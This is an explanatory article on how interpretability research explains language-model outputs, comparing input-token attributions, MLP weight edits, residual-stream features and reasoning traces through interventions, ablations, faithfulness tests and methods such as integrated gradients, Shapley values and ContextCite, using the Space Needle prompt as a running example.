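# Choosing What to Explain in a Language Model: Input Tokens, MLP Weights, Residual-Stream Features and Reasoning Traces

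## What a language model computes and which parts of it get explained

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that the entry comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their replies this way, one entry at a time. Engineers specify the training procedure, but they don't write the rules the model uses to compute these probabilities. Training determines the values of a very large set of numbers, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out, after training, what those numbers do with a given text.

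An explanation in this field accounts for a *behaviour*, meaning an output chosen for study, such as the probability of a particular next word or whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. The explanation's *object* is the kind of thing to which it gives a role in producing that output. The usual objects are the tokens the model read, the weights it stores, the features in its internal state and the reasoning it wrote before answering.

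### From the prompt to the next word

GPT reliably completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used nearly the same sentence to study where a model stores facts. GPT is a transformer, the dominant design for language models.

A tokenizer first splits the text into *tokens*, the entries of the model's vocabulary. Most common words are single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, receives "Needle" as "Need" followed by "le", so the prompt has nine tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of. An explanation in terms of input tokens assigns roles to these nine tokens.

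For each token the model looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the *residual stream*. There is one such vector for each token position, and every layer of the model adds its output to it. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and each does two things in turn. Writing h for the vector at one position:

h′ = h + Attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

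h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

(The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.)

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it compares the current vector with those at earlier positions, turns the comparisons into shares that sum to one, and adds information from those positions to the current vector in those proportions. Attention never draws on later positions, so the vector at "The" contains nothing about the Needle, and "le" is the first position where the whole name is available. The model computes its prediction from the vector at the last position, "of", so any information it uses about the Space Needle has to reach that position through attention.

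The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately:

MLP(h′) = D σ(U h′ + b) + c

The up-projection matrix U turns the vector into a much longer one. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each entry, in the simplest case by setting negative entries to zero, and the down-projection matrix D returns the vector to its original length. Explanations in terms of MLP weights refer to the numbers in U and D. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a rough division of labour in which attention mostly routes information and MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. Newer models vary this design. Llama 3 has a gated MLP, and DeepSeek-V3 has a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only some of many MLPs.

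Because each step only adds, the vector at "of" after the last layer is the sum of 97 terms: the starting vector, 48 attention outputs and 48 MLP outputs. Researchers can therefore ask what any one term contributed, or what the running total represents partway through. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this is a landmark", and researchers often take it to be a direction in the space of these vectors. How far a vector extends along the direction then measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, that pushing the vector along the direction should change the behaviour that goes with the property. The architecture doesn't label these directions, so researchers have to look for them, for instance by training extra networks called sparse autoencoders.

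After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at "of" into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023) gives GPT-2 XL's probabilities for a close variant of the prompt, "The Space Needle is in downtown". "Seattle" has a probability of 0.976, followed by "Bellev", the beginning of Bellevue, at 0.0028 and "Portland" at 0.0022. "Seattle" is about 350 times as probable as "Bellev", so its logit is 5.9 higher.

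The network's computation for this step ends with the probabilities. A separate rule then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to its probability. With random drawing, "Portland" would be picked about twice in a thousand runs, and no account of the network could explain why it was picked on one run and not another. This is one reason to treat a word's probability, rather than the word picked, as the behaviour to explain.

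### Weights and activations

U and D are *weights*. Training fixed their values, and the model applies the same values to every text at every position. The vector h consists of *activations*, which the model computes anew for each input. For the nine-token prompt, GPT-2 XL computes 9 × 48 = 432 residual-stream vectors, one for each position after each layer. A different prompt gives different vectors, except at any opening tokens the two prompts share. Attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so the vectors at "le" are the same whether the sentence continues with "is in the city of" or "opened in".

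Activations and weights call for different experiments. Meng and colleagues changed activations during a single run to find the steps that matter for recalling a fact, and changed weights to test whether they could replace the fact. A weight edit persists for every later input, whereas an activation change affects only that run. Anyone who edits the weights so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris therefore also has to check whether its answers about the Eiffel Tower have changed.

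Features belong to both sides of this distinction. The direction that represents a property is supposed to stay the same across inputs, while the amount of the feature present is an activation, which varies with the input. A claim about a feature therefore covers both what the direction means in general and what it did on a particular prompt.

### The reasoning trace

A model can answer the Space Needle prompt without writing out intermediate steps. If it were asked instead which US state the Space Needle is in, it might write "The Space Needle is in Seattle, and Seattle is in Washington" before answering. That text is a *reasoning trace*, and unlike the other objects, it is several things at once.

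A reasoning trace is both output and input. The model generates each token from probabilities, as just described, then appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Attention can therefore use "Seattle" at every later position exactly as if the user had typed it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) stresses that only the text passes from one step to the next. Models do cache earlier activations, but only to save time, since they could recompute them from the tokens. The paper compares this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing one's memory every ten seconds, with time to add a single word before each loss. The whiteboard has to hold whatever the next round will need, but it doesn't have to show how the solver arrived at what is written there.

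The trace also reads like an explanation, unlike a weight matrix or an activation vector. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on) to show why this resemblance can mislead. A program can compute each number from the ones before it; for instance, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that writes down each number and reads the list back needs every entry, but the list doesn't show the multiplication. Another program could add ten to each number when writing it and subtract ten when reading it. It would work just as well, but a person who read its list (11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52) literally would be wrong about every number.

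The example shows that a model can need a trace to reach an answer even when the trace doesn't describe how the model reached it. Whether the traces of actual models are like this is an empirical question. Levy and colleagues hold that the evidence already shows that traces don't describe how models reach their answers. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that a trace may be wrong or unfaithful, and that later computation may ignore it, but maintains that the extra tokens can give the model additional steps of computation.

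### Intervening on a model

Every explanation has to divide the object being explained into *units*, each with its own score or description. The size of the units is the explanation's *granularity*. In the input, a unit can be a token, a word or a phrase. Inside the network, it can be a whole layer or a single number.

To test whether a unit matters, researchers carry out an *intervention*: they change the unit deliberately and watch the behaviour. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect of a unit z as a difference,

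effect = m(z as it was) − m(z set to another value),

where m is whatever number measures the behaviour. Arora's notebook contains an example. Following Meng and colleagues, it adds random noise to the starting vectors of the four tokens in "The Space Needle" and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. The probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.976 to 0.026, an effect of 0.95. The noise hits all four tokens together, so the result concerns the phrase, and it is no evidence about "Need" or "le" taken separately.

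The result also depends on which behaviour is chosen. After the noise, the ten most probable next tokens are Los, San, Seattle, Toronto, Chicago, Houston, Atlanta, Austin, St and Denver, all of them North American cities or the start of one's name. If the behaviour had been "names a city", the same intervention would have shown almost no effect, presumably because "in downtown" is enough to make a city likely. Even for a fixed pair of words, the change can be measured in different ways. The logit of "Seattle" starts 6.6 above that of "San" and ends 0.2 below it, which describes the change quite differently from a drop in probability.

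An *ablation* is an intervention that removes a unit or replaces it with something uninformative. A unit inside a network cannot simply be removed, because the next computation needs a number as input, so researchers substitute a number called the *reference value*. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists the common choices as zero, the unit's average over a dataset, or its value on a different input. Noise, as described above, is another option.

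These choices test different things. If the replacement comes from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the intervention can reveal parts of the model that distinguish the two landmarks, but it will miss a part that registers "landmark" in both. Mueller and colleagues describe this as high precision and low recall. Replacing with an average or zero finds more parts, including some of little interest. In their example, ablating a neuron that responds to the word "dog" may make the verb "is" less likely after it, though the neuron has no general role in grammar. Zero has a further drawback, since a unit's usual resting value may not be zero. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), researchers often leave such choices unstated, although the outcome depends on them.

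### Inputs and activations unlike any in training

Every ablation risks giving the model something *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike anything in its training. The model's response may then reflect the unusual input rather than the loss of the unit. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone trains a model to judge the sentiment of single words, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a special MASK token. Every score depends on the model's output for MASK. But MASK never appeared in that training, so the output for it, and therefore part of every score, comes largely from accidents such as the random values the model's weights started with.

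Activations have the same problem, even when every replacement comes from a genuine run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations of some kind lie within distance r of a centre, and two of them are on the edge, at (r, 0) and (0, r) relative to it. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41 per cent further out than the edge. Grant and colleagues found that three widely used methods produce such unnatural activations. These are harmless when the difference doesn't affect later layers, but harmful when they trigger a pathway the model never normally uses and still produce the output the researcher expected.

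Controls can help rule out general disruption as the cause of an intervention's effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how models state their confidence in an answer. One of its interventions disturbed the residual stream about equally at two neighbouring positions, but recovered 24.3 per cent of the confidence at one and none at the other. General disruption would not explain that difference. The list of cities in Arora's notebook is weaker evidence of the same kind. No real token has a noisy starting vector, but a badly disrupted model would be unlikely to keep producing cities.

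### Faithfulness and plausibility

Interventions are needed because an explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from *plausibility*, how convincing people find it. They imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but in fact highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible, and they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlighting doesn't show which words the model used.

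Readers' approval and better decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. This matters especially for text that a model writes about itself. Training on human writing rewards human-sounding answers, so such text is plausible by default, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out.

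Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out and will fail to match the model on some inputs, so Jacovi and Goldberg ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Researchers measure this indirectly, using proxies such as the interventions above. Each proxy relies on its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can change from one task or model to another.

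## Choosing what to explain and how large each unit should be

An intervention can test an explanation only if the explanation is definite about what to change and what should happen. "GPT completes the prompt with 'Seattle' because it knows about the Space Needle" is definite about neither, so no experiment could count against it. A claim that a test could refute has six parts. For the noise experiment on "The Space Needle is in downtown", they are:

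1. the *behaviour*: "Seattle" as the next token
2. the *object*: the input tokens
3. the *unit*: the four tokens of "The Space Needle", taken together
4. the *intervention*: changing the starting vectors of those tokens
5. the *reference value*: the same vectors plus random noise
6. the *measure*: the fall in the probability of "Seattle"

The claim can be stated as "Adding random noise to the starting vectors of 'The Space Needle' lowers the probability of 'Seattle' by at least 0.5." The measured fall of 0.95 supports this claim, and a fall of 0.1 would have refuted it. The 0.5 threshold is a choice, and Barez and colleagues concede that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding, so it is safer to set the number before running the test.

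*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reviews methods that divide a prediction among the parts of its input, and argues that every such method makes assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Methods disagree partly because they use different reference values, which define what it means for a word to be absent. For example, to measure what "Needle" contributes to "The Space Needle is in the city of", one method replaces it with a random word. Another averages over the words that are plausible given the rest of the sentence, and "Needle" is one of the most likely. The second method often restores the original prompt, so it gives "Needle" a lower score.

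The measure can also fail to match the claim. A researcher might train a small classifier to read "Seattle" off the residual-stream vector at "le". High accuracy would show that the information can be recovered from the vector, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch as one of four ways interpretability findings go wrong, and recommends stating whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

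### One formula for four objects

The last four parts of the claim fit into the formula for a unit's effect, whose full name is the *indirect effect*:

IE = m(x with z at its natural value) − m(x with z set to another value)

Here x is the input, and z and m are the unit and the measure, as before. The name comes from causal mediation analysis, which studies the steps, or mediators, between a cause and its effect. Mueller and colleagues organise their survey of interpretability around the choice of z. A large positive value means the behaviour depended on z having its natural value. Meng and colleagues reverse the comparison by damaging the input and then restoring one activation.

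The formula takes all four objects, though z means something different each time.

For input tokens, z is part of x. The difference is then a total effect in causal terms, because it includes the input's influence through every later step without isolating any one of them.

For weights, z is a single number or a whole matrix. Changing z gives a different model, and m compares the two models on the same input.

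For features, z is the amount a of a direction d in the residual stream. If d has length one, the intervention replaces the vector h with h + (a′ − a)d, which changes the amount from a to a′ and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

For a reasoning trace, z is text between the question and the answer, so it is literally a mediator. Because the model samples its tokens at random, m has to be a proportion over many runs, such as how often the answer is "Washington". When changing a sentence in the trace, the researcher must also decide whether to have the model rewrite the later sentences or keep the old ones, because the two procedures measure different effects.

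A small indirect effect can be misleading for any of these objects. Mueller and colleagues report that when researchers change one attention head (one of several units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer), other heads can compensate, so the output hardly changes. This shows that the model doesn't need the head, but the head may still contribute to the output in an ordinary run.

### Four claims about the Space Needle

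With the formula in place, each object yields a claim that could turn out false. The thresholds are again only illustrations.

- **Input tokens.** In "The Space Needle is in the city of", replacing "Space Needle" with "Eiffel Tower" lowers the probability of "Seattle" by at least 0.5.
- **MLP weights.** Editing the down-projection matrix of one middle layer, so that it associates the Space Needle with Paris, makes "Paris" more probable than "Seattle" on this prompt and its paraphrases, and leaves the answers about other landmarks as they were.
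- **Residual-stream features.** A certain direction after a middle layer represents "is in Seattle". Lowering its amount at "le" to the average for other landmarks lowers the probability of "Seattle" by at least 0.5, and in a large sample of text the direction is strongly present mainly where the text concerns something in Seattle.
- **Reasoning trace.** Asked which state the Space Needle is in, the model writes "The Space Needle is in Seattle" before it answers. Replacing "Seattle" with "Portland" in that sentence, and letting the model continue, at least halves the share of runs that end in "Washington".

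The fourth claim is about a different behaviour from the others, because the original prompt doesn't need a reasoning trace. All four claims could be true, and refuting one need not refute the rest. For instance, if the edit to one layer fails, the landmark's name may still matter, and the model may store the fact elsewhere.

They also differ in how much they cover:

| Object | What the claim covers | A result that would refute it |
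|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | One prompt | "Seattle" stays probable without the name |
| MLP weights | Every prompt that uses the weight | Paraphrases still give "Seattle", or the Eiffel Tower moves too |
| Residual-stream features | A whole distribution of text | The direction is just as strong in text about Portland |
| Reasoning trace | One sample among many possible ones | "Washington" stays as common after the change |

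In the MLP formula, each weight in the down-projection matrix D multiplies one entry of the vector that comes out of the nonlinearity, so the weight has no effect on inputs where that entry is zero. A claim about a weight therefore covers only the inputs where the entry is nonzero, and a researcher has to identify those inputs.

The wider claims need evidence from more than one prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* finds that exact indirect effects computed on single inputs vary a great deal, so an effect on one prompt isn't a fixed property of a component. This doesn't affect a token claim about one prompt, but it is a serious problem for anyone who measures a matrix on the Space Needle prompt and concludes that the matrix stores facts about landmarks. The trace claim has a similar problem because on another run the model might write "Washington" straight away,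 and there would be no sentence about Seattle to replace.

### Counting the units

The size of the units determines how many there are, and with that the cost of a search and the number of chance findings.

The prompt has nine tokens. Replacing them one at a time takes nine runs, in addition to the original run. Replacing every possible set of them takes 2⁹ − 1 = 511 runs, which is still feasible. But a prompt with 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ such sets, which is too many to try.

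Weights are far more numerous. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, has 28 layers, and the down-projection matrix in each has 16,384 × 4,096 = 67,108,864 weights. At 100 runs per second, changing the weights of one matrix one at a time would take almost eight days for a single prompt. Testing larger units is much faster. The matrix has 16,384 columns, one for each *neuron* (an entry of the longer vector inside the MLP), and testing them one at a time would take under three minutes. Testing the whole matrix takes one run, but the result doesn't show which part of the matrix mattered.

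Activation space contains infinitely many directions, so nobody can search them exhaustively. A sparse autoencoder reduces them to a finite list, typically of tens of thousands of latents or more. On a single prompt, only a few latents are active at each position, and setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing, so only the active ones need to be tested. Checking a latent's label takes more work, because the label is supposed to hold across a distribution and has to be compared with where the latent is active in a large amount of text.

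A trace has only tens or hundreds of sentences, but testing each one takes a lot of computation. Testing 50 sentences with 100 continuations each requires the model to generate 5,000 continuations. Even then, if about half of a sentence's continuations give a particular result, that share has a standard error of five percentage points.

Researchers can avoid some of this cost with calculus. For a small change in an activation,

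m(z) − m(z′) ≈ (z − z′) · ∂m/∂z,

and one backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every unit at once. This method, attribution patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units there are. Mueller and colleagues warn that it is not always accurate, as one would expect when the change is large and the network far from linear. It also scores units one by one. For sets of units, researchers fall back on shortcuts such as adding the best unit at each step, which Mueller and colleagues don't regard as a full solution.

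Testing more units also produces more false positives. At the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05, a unit with no effect will test positive about one time in twenty. If no unit had any effect, the expected number of false positives would be 0.45 from nine tokens, 2.5 from 50 sentences, about 1,600 from 32,768 latents, and over three million from the weights of one GPT-J matrix.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a demonstration of this in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, an older language model, with random weights. For each layer and each main axis of variation,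 it tested whether the model's activations on 300 film-review sentences correlated with whether the sentences were positive. Some correlations passed the 0.05 criterion, even though a network with random weights has learned nothing about films.

The simplest correction, due to Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For the GPT-J matrix this gives 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, a threshold that real effects could easily fail to meet. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead limits the share of false positives among the latents it accepts, using *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the latents that resemble them statistically but have no link of their own to the behaviour. To be accepted, a latent must show a stronger link to the behaviour than its copy does. The paper presents its 129 accepted latents as containing at most 10 per cent false positives, but the guarantee holds on average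 over repeated analyses, and the share in any one list can be higher.

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't catch every false positive. A result can be far stronger than chance but no stronger than what the same method finds in a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis on such networks as well. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so at least 20 are needed for a p-value below 0.05. This takes little compute for most methods, and it works for units of any size.

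### Matching the unit to the goal

The largest units take the fewest resources to study, but Mueller and colleagues describe what a researcher gives up by using them. They want an explanation to use as little of the network as possible (sparsity), hold for as much data as possible (generality), explain the chosen behaviour and little else (selectivity), and match the model (faithfulness). Large units tend to do better on generality, and small ones on sparsity and selectivity. The smallest units can be less faithful, because researchers usually have to train another network to find them, and that network may learn things the model doesn't contain.

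A whole layer can be too large a unit. Suppose a researcher records every vector after layer 20 while the model reads a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, then uses them to replace the corresponding vectors in a run on a prompt about the Space Needle. Everything the later layers receive now comes from the Eiffel Tower prompt, so the output is exactly what that prompt would have given. The same would happen at layer 10 or layer 30, so the researcher learns nothing about layer 20 in particular, even though the effect is large. Deleting an entire reasoning trace has a similar weakness, since it shows at most that the model needs some trace.

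Single neurons are easy to list and test, but many respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues imagine one that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Changing it would affect all three, and no short label would fit. Sets of neurons can capture a concept spread across several neurons, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Directions can isolate one concept more cleanly, but finding them requires extra training.

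They argue that which of these to use depends on the goal. For *explaining* a behaviour without a prior idea of how it works, they recommend starting from fine-grained directions that a method such as a sparse autoencoder finds without labels. The results must be sparse, general, selective, faithful and understandable to people. People or another language model must also write labels for the directions, which is expensive, and the labels can cover cases where the direction is absent or miss cases where it is present.

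For *verifying a hypothesis*, they recommend subspaces, which are groups of directions that a search procedure fits to a variable in the hypothesis. A researcher might suppose that the model first works out the city and then the state. To test this, the researcher takes the "city" subspace from a run about a landmark in Portland, inserts it into the run about the Space Needle, and checks whether the answer changes to Oregon. Understandability matters less here because the researcher supplied the concepts, but the method depends on a good guess. Researchers who studied a model trained on the board game Othello first assumed that it represented pieces as black or white. Later work found that it represented them as "mine" or "the opponent's", labels that swap at every turn.

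An exhaustive search over layers or neurons may be enough to *localise* a behaviour, for instance in order to edit it. The search succeeds if the edit works, including on new inputs, and has no side effects. Localisation is the least demanding goal because nobody has to understand the unit, but it is also the easiest to overstate. For example, finding the layer where a change alters the output "Seattle" doesn't explain how that layer produces it.

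### Shared methods and separate tests

Researchers who study inputs and researchers who study the inside of the network have mostly worked apart. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that they use the same techniques. The paper compares methods that attribute a model's output to parts of the input, to training examples, and to internal components. (It calls the parts of the input "features", which are not the features of the residual stream.)

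In each field, some methods remove a unit and measure the change. For an image, this can mean covering a region with a grey square. For training data, it means retraining the model without one example, and for components it means changing an activation. A second group of methods estimates the change from gradients, as attribution patching does. A third removes many random sets of units and fits a linear model to the results,

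m ≈ b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ,

where each s is 1 if the unit was present and 0 if it wasn't, and the coefficients w serve as scores. The fields also evaluate scores in similar ways. They remove the units with high scores to see whether performance drops, use the scores for a practical task, or ask people to judge them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a technique from one field can fill a gap in another. Second derivatives, for example, are common in work on training data, but the paper lists no method that uses them for components.

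The same paper also reports the argument for keeping the fields separate, which is that each has its own aims and best practice and needs to be compared with different alternatives. A method that scores components should be compared with pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, while a method that scores inputs should be compared with models that are interpretable by design. Zhang and colleagues accept that separate study makes such comparisons easier, but hold that unification is still possible and productive.

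Their classification is a good reason to borrow techniques but a weaker reason to use the same tests everywhere, because the objects can fail in different ways. A weight edit, unlike a token replacement, needs a check that unrelated facts are unaffected. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so researchers have to know how much the model's output depends on the part it misses. Replacing a token may produce a prompt unlike any text in training. A reasoning trace can end differently from one run to the next without any intervention, so researchers first need to measure how much the answer varies by itself. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that researchers who explain a model's internals using a trained substitute for part of it must first show that the substitute behaves like the original.

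### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions that allow for such differences. They write s(S, x) for the indirect effect of a set of units S when the model processes input x.

*Attribution faithfulness* is how well a method's scores agree with the effects s(S, x) that interventions produce. The paper measures this with a correlation, but the correlation would still be perfect if every score were twice the actual effect, so the paper also measures the average size of the error.

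*Completeness* is how much of the behaviour the units account for. One way to measure it is the share of inputs on which the units' effect exceeds a chosen minimum. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour) typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

*Stability* is whether the finding survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different random seed or a paraphrase. For paraphrases, the score is 1 minus the ratio of the effect's variance to the average of its squared values. Effects of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on three paraphrases give a score of 0.70, and three equal effects give 1.

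*Causal validity* covers three questions: whether the behaviour needs the units, whether the units are enough to produce it, and whether they affect anything else. The score for the first is

necessity = 1 − (average m after ablation) / (average m before).

With probability as the measure, the necessity of "The Space Needle" under noise is 1 − 0.026/0.976 = 0.97. If m is instead the gap between the logits of "Seattle" and "San", which fell from 6.6 to −0.2, necessity is 1.03. A unit cannot account for more than the whole behaviour, so the formula suits measures that cannot become negative. The paper recommends comparing such scores with those of the same number of random units.

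*Human interpretability* means that people can use the explanation, for instance to predict the model's output on new inputs better than they could without it.

The authors give detailed guidance for sparse autoencoders, circuits, probes (classifiers that read information off activations) and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to activations to change behaviour). They give none for input tokens, single weights or reasoning traces, but their definitions extend to them:

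| Dimension | Input tokens | MLP weights | Residual-stream features | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do scores match the effect of replacing each token? | Do scores match the effect of changing the weights? | Do scores match the effect of changing the feature? | Do scores match the effect of replacing each sentence? |
| Completeness | How much of the probability do the top tokens account for? | On how many prompts about the fact do the weights matter? | How much of the activation does the SAE rebuild? | How much of the change in answers do the top sentences account for? |
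| Stability | Do paraphrases give similar scores? | Does the effect hold across prompts? | Do SAEs with other random seeds find the feature? | Do new samples show the same pattern? |
| Causal validity | Is the landmark's name enough for "Seattle"? | Do other landmarks keep their cities? | Does unrelated text stay the same? | Does the answer survive without the sentence? |
| Human interpretability | Can people predict the output for a changed prompt? | Can people predict which answers an edit will change? | Do people agree on the label? | Can people predict the answer to a variant of the question? |

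Filling in every cell would take a lot of resources, particularly where it requires human participants, and Barez and colleagues admit that the full set may not be feasible for large studies. They still want researchers to report all five dimensions, because a method can do well on one and badly on another. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words at random. It would help people notice errors and could score well on human interpretability. But it would fail a test of attribution faithfulness, because replacing the highlighted words would change the output no more, on average, than replacing other words of the same kind.

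## Scoring input tokens and testing the scores

Random token scores are easy to detect because they have nothing to do with the model. The methods researchers use all compute their scores from the model, but they still disagree about the same prompt. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", each method returns nine scores, one per token, and what a high score means depends on the method's formula.

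### Four formulas for a token's score

Let m(S) be the measured behaviour when the tokens in a set S keep their natural values and every other token takes its reference value. N is the full set of n tokens, so m(N) is the behaviour measured on the original prompt.

*Occlusion* removes one token and records the change:

score of i = m(N) − m(N without i)

This is the indirect effect again, applied to one token after another. It measures what a token contributes when all the others are present.

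*Gradient × input* avoids a separate run for each token by using the gradient, as attribution patching does, with zero as the reference value. If eᵢ is the token's starting vector,

score of i = eᵢ · ∂m/∂eᵢ

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The score assumes that m would keep changing at its present rate as eᵢ shrank to zero. That assumption fails where the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example m = 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1. Taking x down to 0 lowers m by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the input that produced almost the whole output gets a score of 0.034.

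*Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the slope over a path. The path runs in a straight line from reference vectors r to the actual vectors e, and

score of i = (eᵢ − rᵢ) · (average of ∂m/∂eᵢ along the path)

In the same example the score is 0.993, the full difference. The scores of all the tokens add up to m at e minus m at r, a property called *completeness*. Researchers approximate the average with 20 to 300 points on the path. The choice of r can change the scores, and each set of scores is correct for its own r. Suppose m = x₁x₂ and both inputs are 1. With r = (0, 0), each input scores 0.5, but with r = (1, 0), only x₂ changes along the path, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1.

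*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Start with every token at its reference value and restore the tokens one at a time in random order. A token's Shapley value is the average change in m at the moment it comes back:

score of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ m(S with i) − m(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in S come back before i. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total change, interchangeable tokens score the same, a token that never changes anything scores zero, and a token's score for the sum of two behaviours is the sum of its scores for each. The exact calculation needs a model run for every possible set of tokens. This is generally impractical beyond about 20 tokens,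 so researchers sample random orders instead.

### ContextCite's sparse surrogate

When a prompt contains a whole article, even one run per token is expensive. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, proposed a cheaper method for such prompts. It divides the supplied text into *sources*, usually sentences, and estimates all their scores from a few dozen runs in which many sources are missing at once. The steps are:

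1. The model writes a response with the full text in front of it.
2. The method deletes a random selection of sources, keeping each one with probability one half.
3. It computes the probability p that the model now gives to the original response. The model doesn't write a new one.
4. It converts p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. After enough runs, it fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present.

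This is the linear model of present and absent units from the previous section, called a *surrogate* because it stands in for the language model. The method finds its weights, which are the scores, by minimising

Σ (log-odds − b − w₁v₁ − … − w_d v_d)² + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

where v is 1 for a source that was present and 0 for one that wasn't, and the first sum runs over the runs. The second part, a penalty known as LASSO, pushes small weights to exactly zero. Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities do, because a straight line can go above 1 or below 0 and a probability can't. In these units, the fall in the probability of "Seattle" from 0.976 to 0.026 under noise is a fall from 3.7 to −3.6.

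In the main example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Meta's open model Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite scored the sentences with 32 runs, whereas occlusion would have needed 98. Without the penalty, 32 runs could not determine the scores, because infinitely many sets of 98 weights would fit the results perfectly. The penalty selects a solution with few nonzero weights, which is a good choice only if few sentences matter. To check this, the researchers counted the sources whose removal changed the probability of a statement in a summary or an answer at least twofold. The number was usually small, even when the text was long.

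In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for nearly all the variation in the results. The results formed four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one. A linear surrogate can describe such a case well, but it does worse when the effect of one sentence depends on another.

### What the score explains when the output is a passage

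For a single next token, m can simply be that token's probability. For a passage, ContextCite uses the probability of the whole passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithms add:

log p(r₁ … r_k) = log p(r₁) + log p(r₂ | r₁) + … + log p(r_k | r₁ … r_{k−1})

Every term also depends on the supplied text and the question, so the score applies only to one exact wording. If deleting a sentence makes "It stands in Seattle" more probable than "It is in Seattle", the original passage becomes less probable even though the new wording means the same thing. A few tokens, such as a name or a date, can also account for most of the change in a long passage's probability.

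A researcher can instead score one statement within the response. ContextCite then holds the earlier part of the response fixed and measures the statement's probability given that part. Suppose the model copies a date from an article into its first sentence and repeats it in its third. Deleting the date from the article may barely change the third sentence's probability, because the model can still read the date in its first sentence. The low score is correct for the third sentence given the first, but it doesn't mean that the date came from somewhere other than the article.

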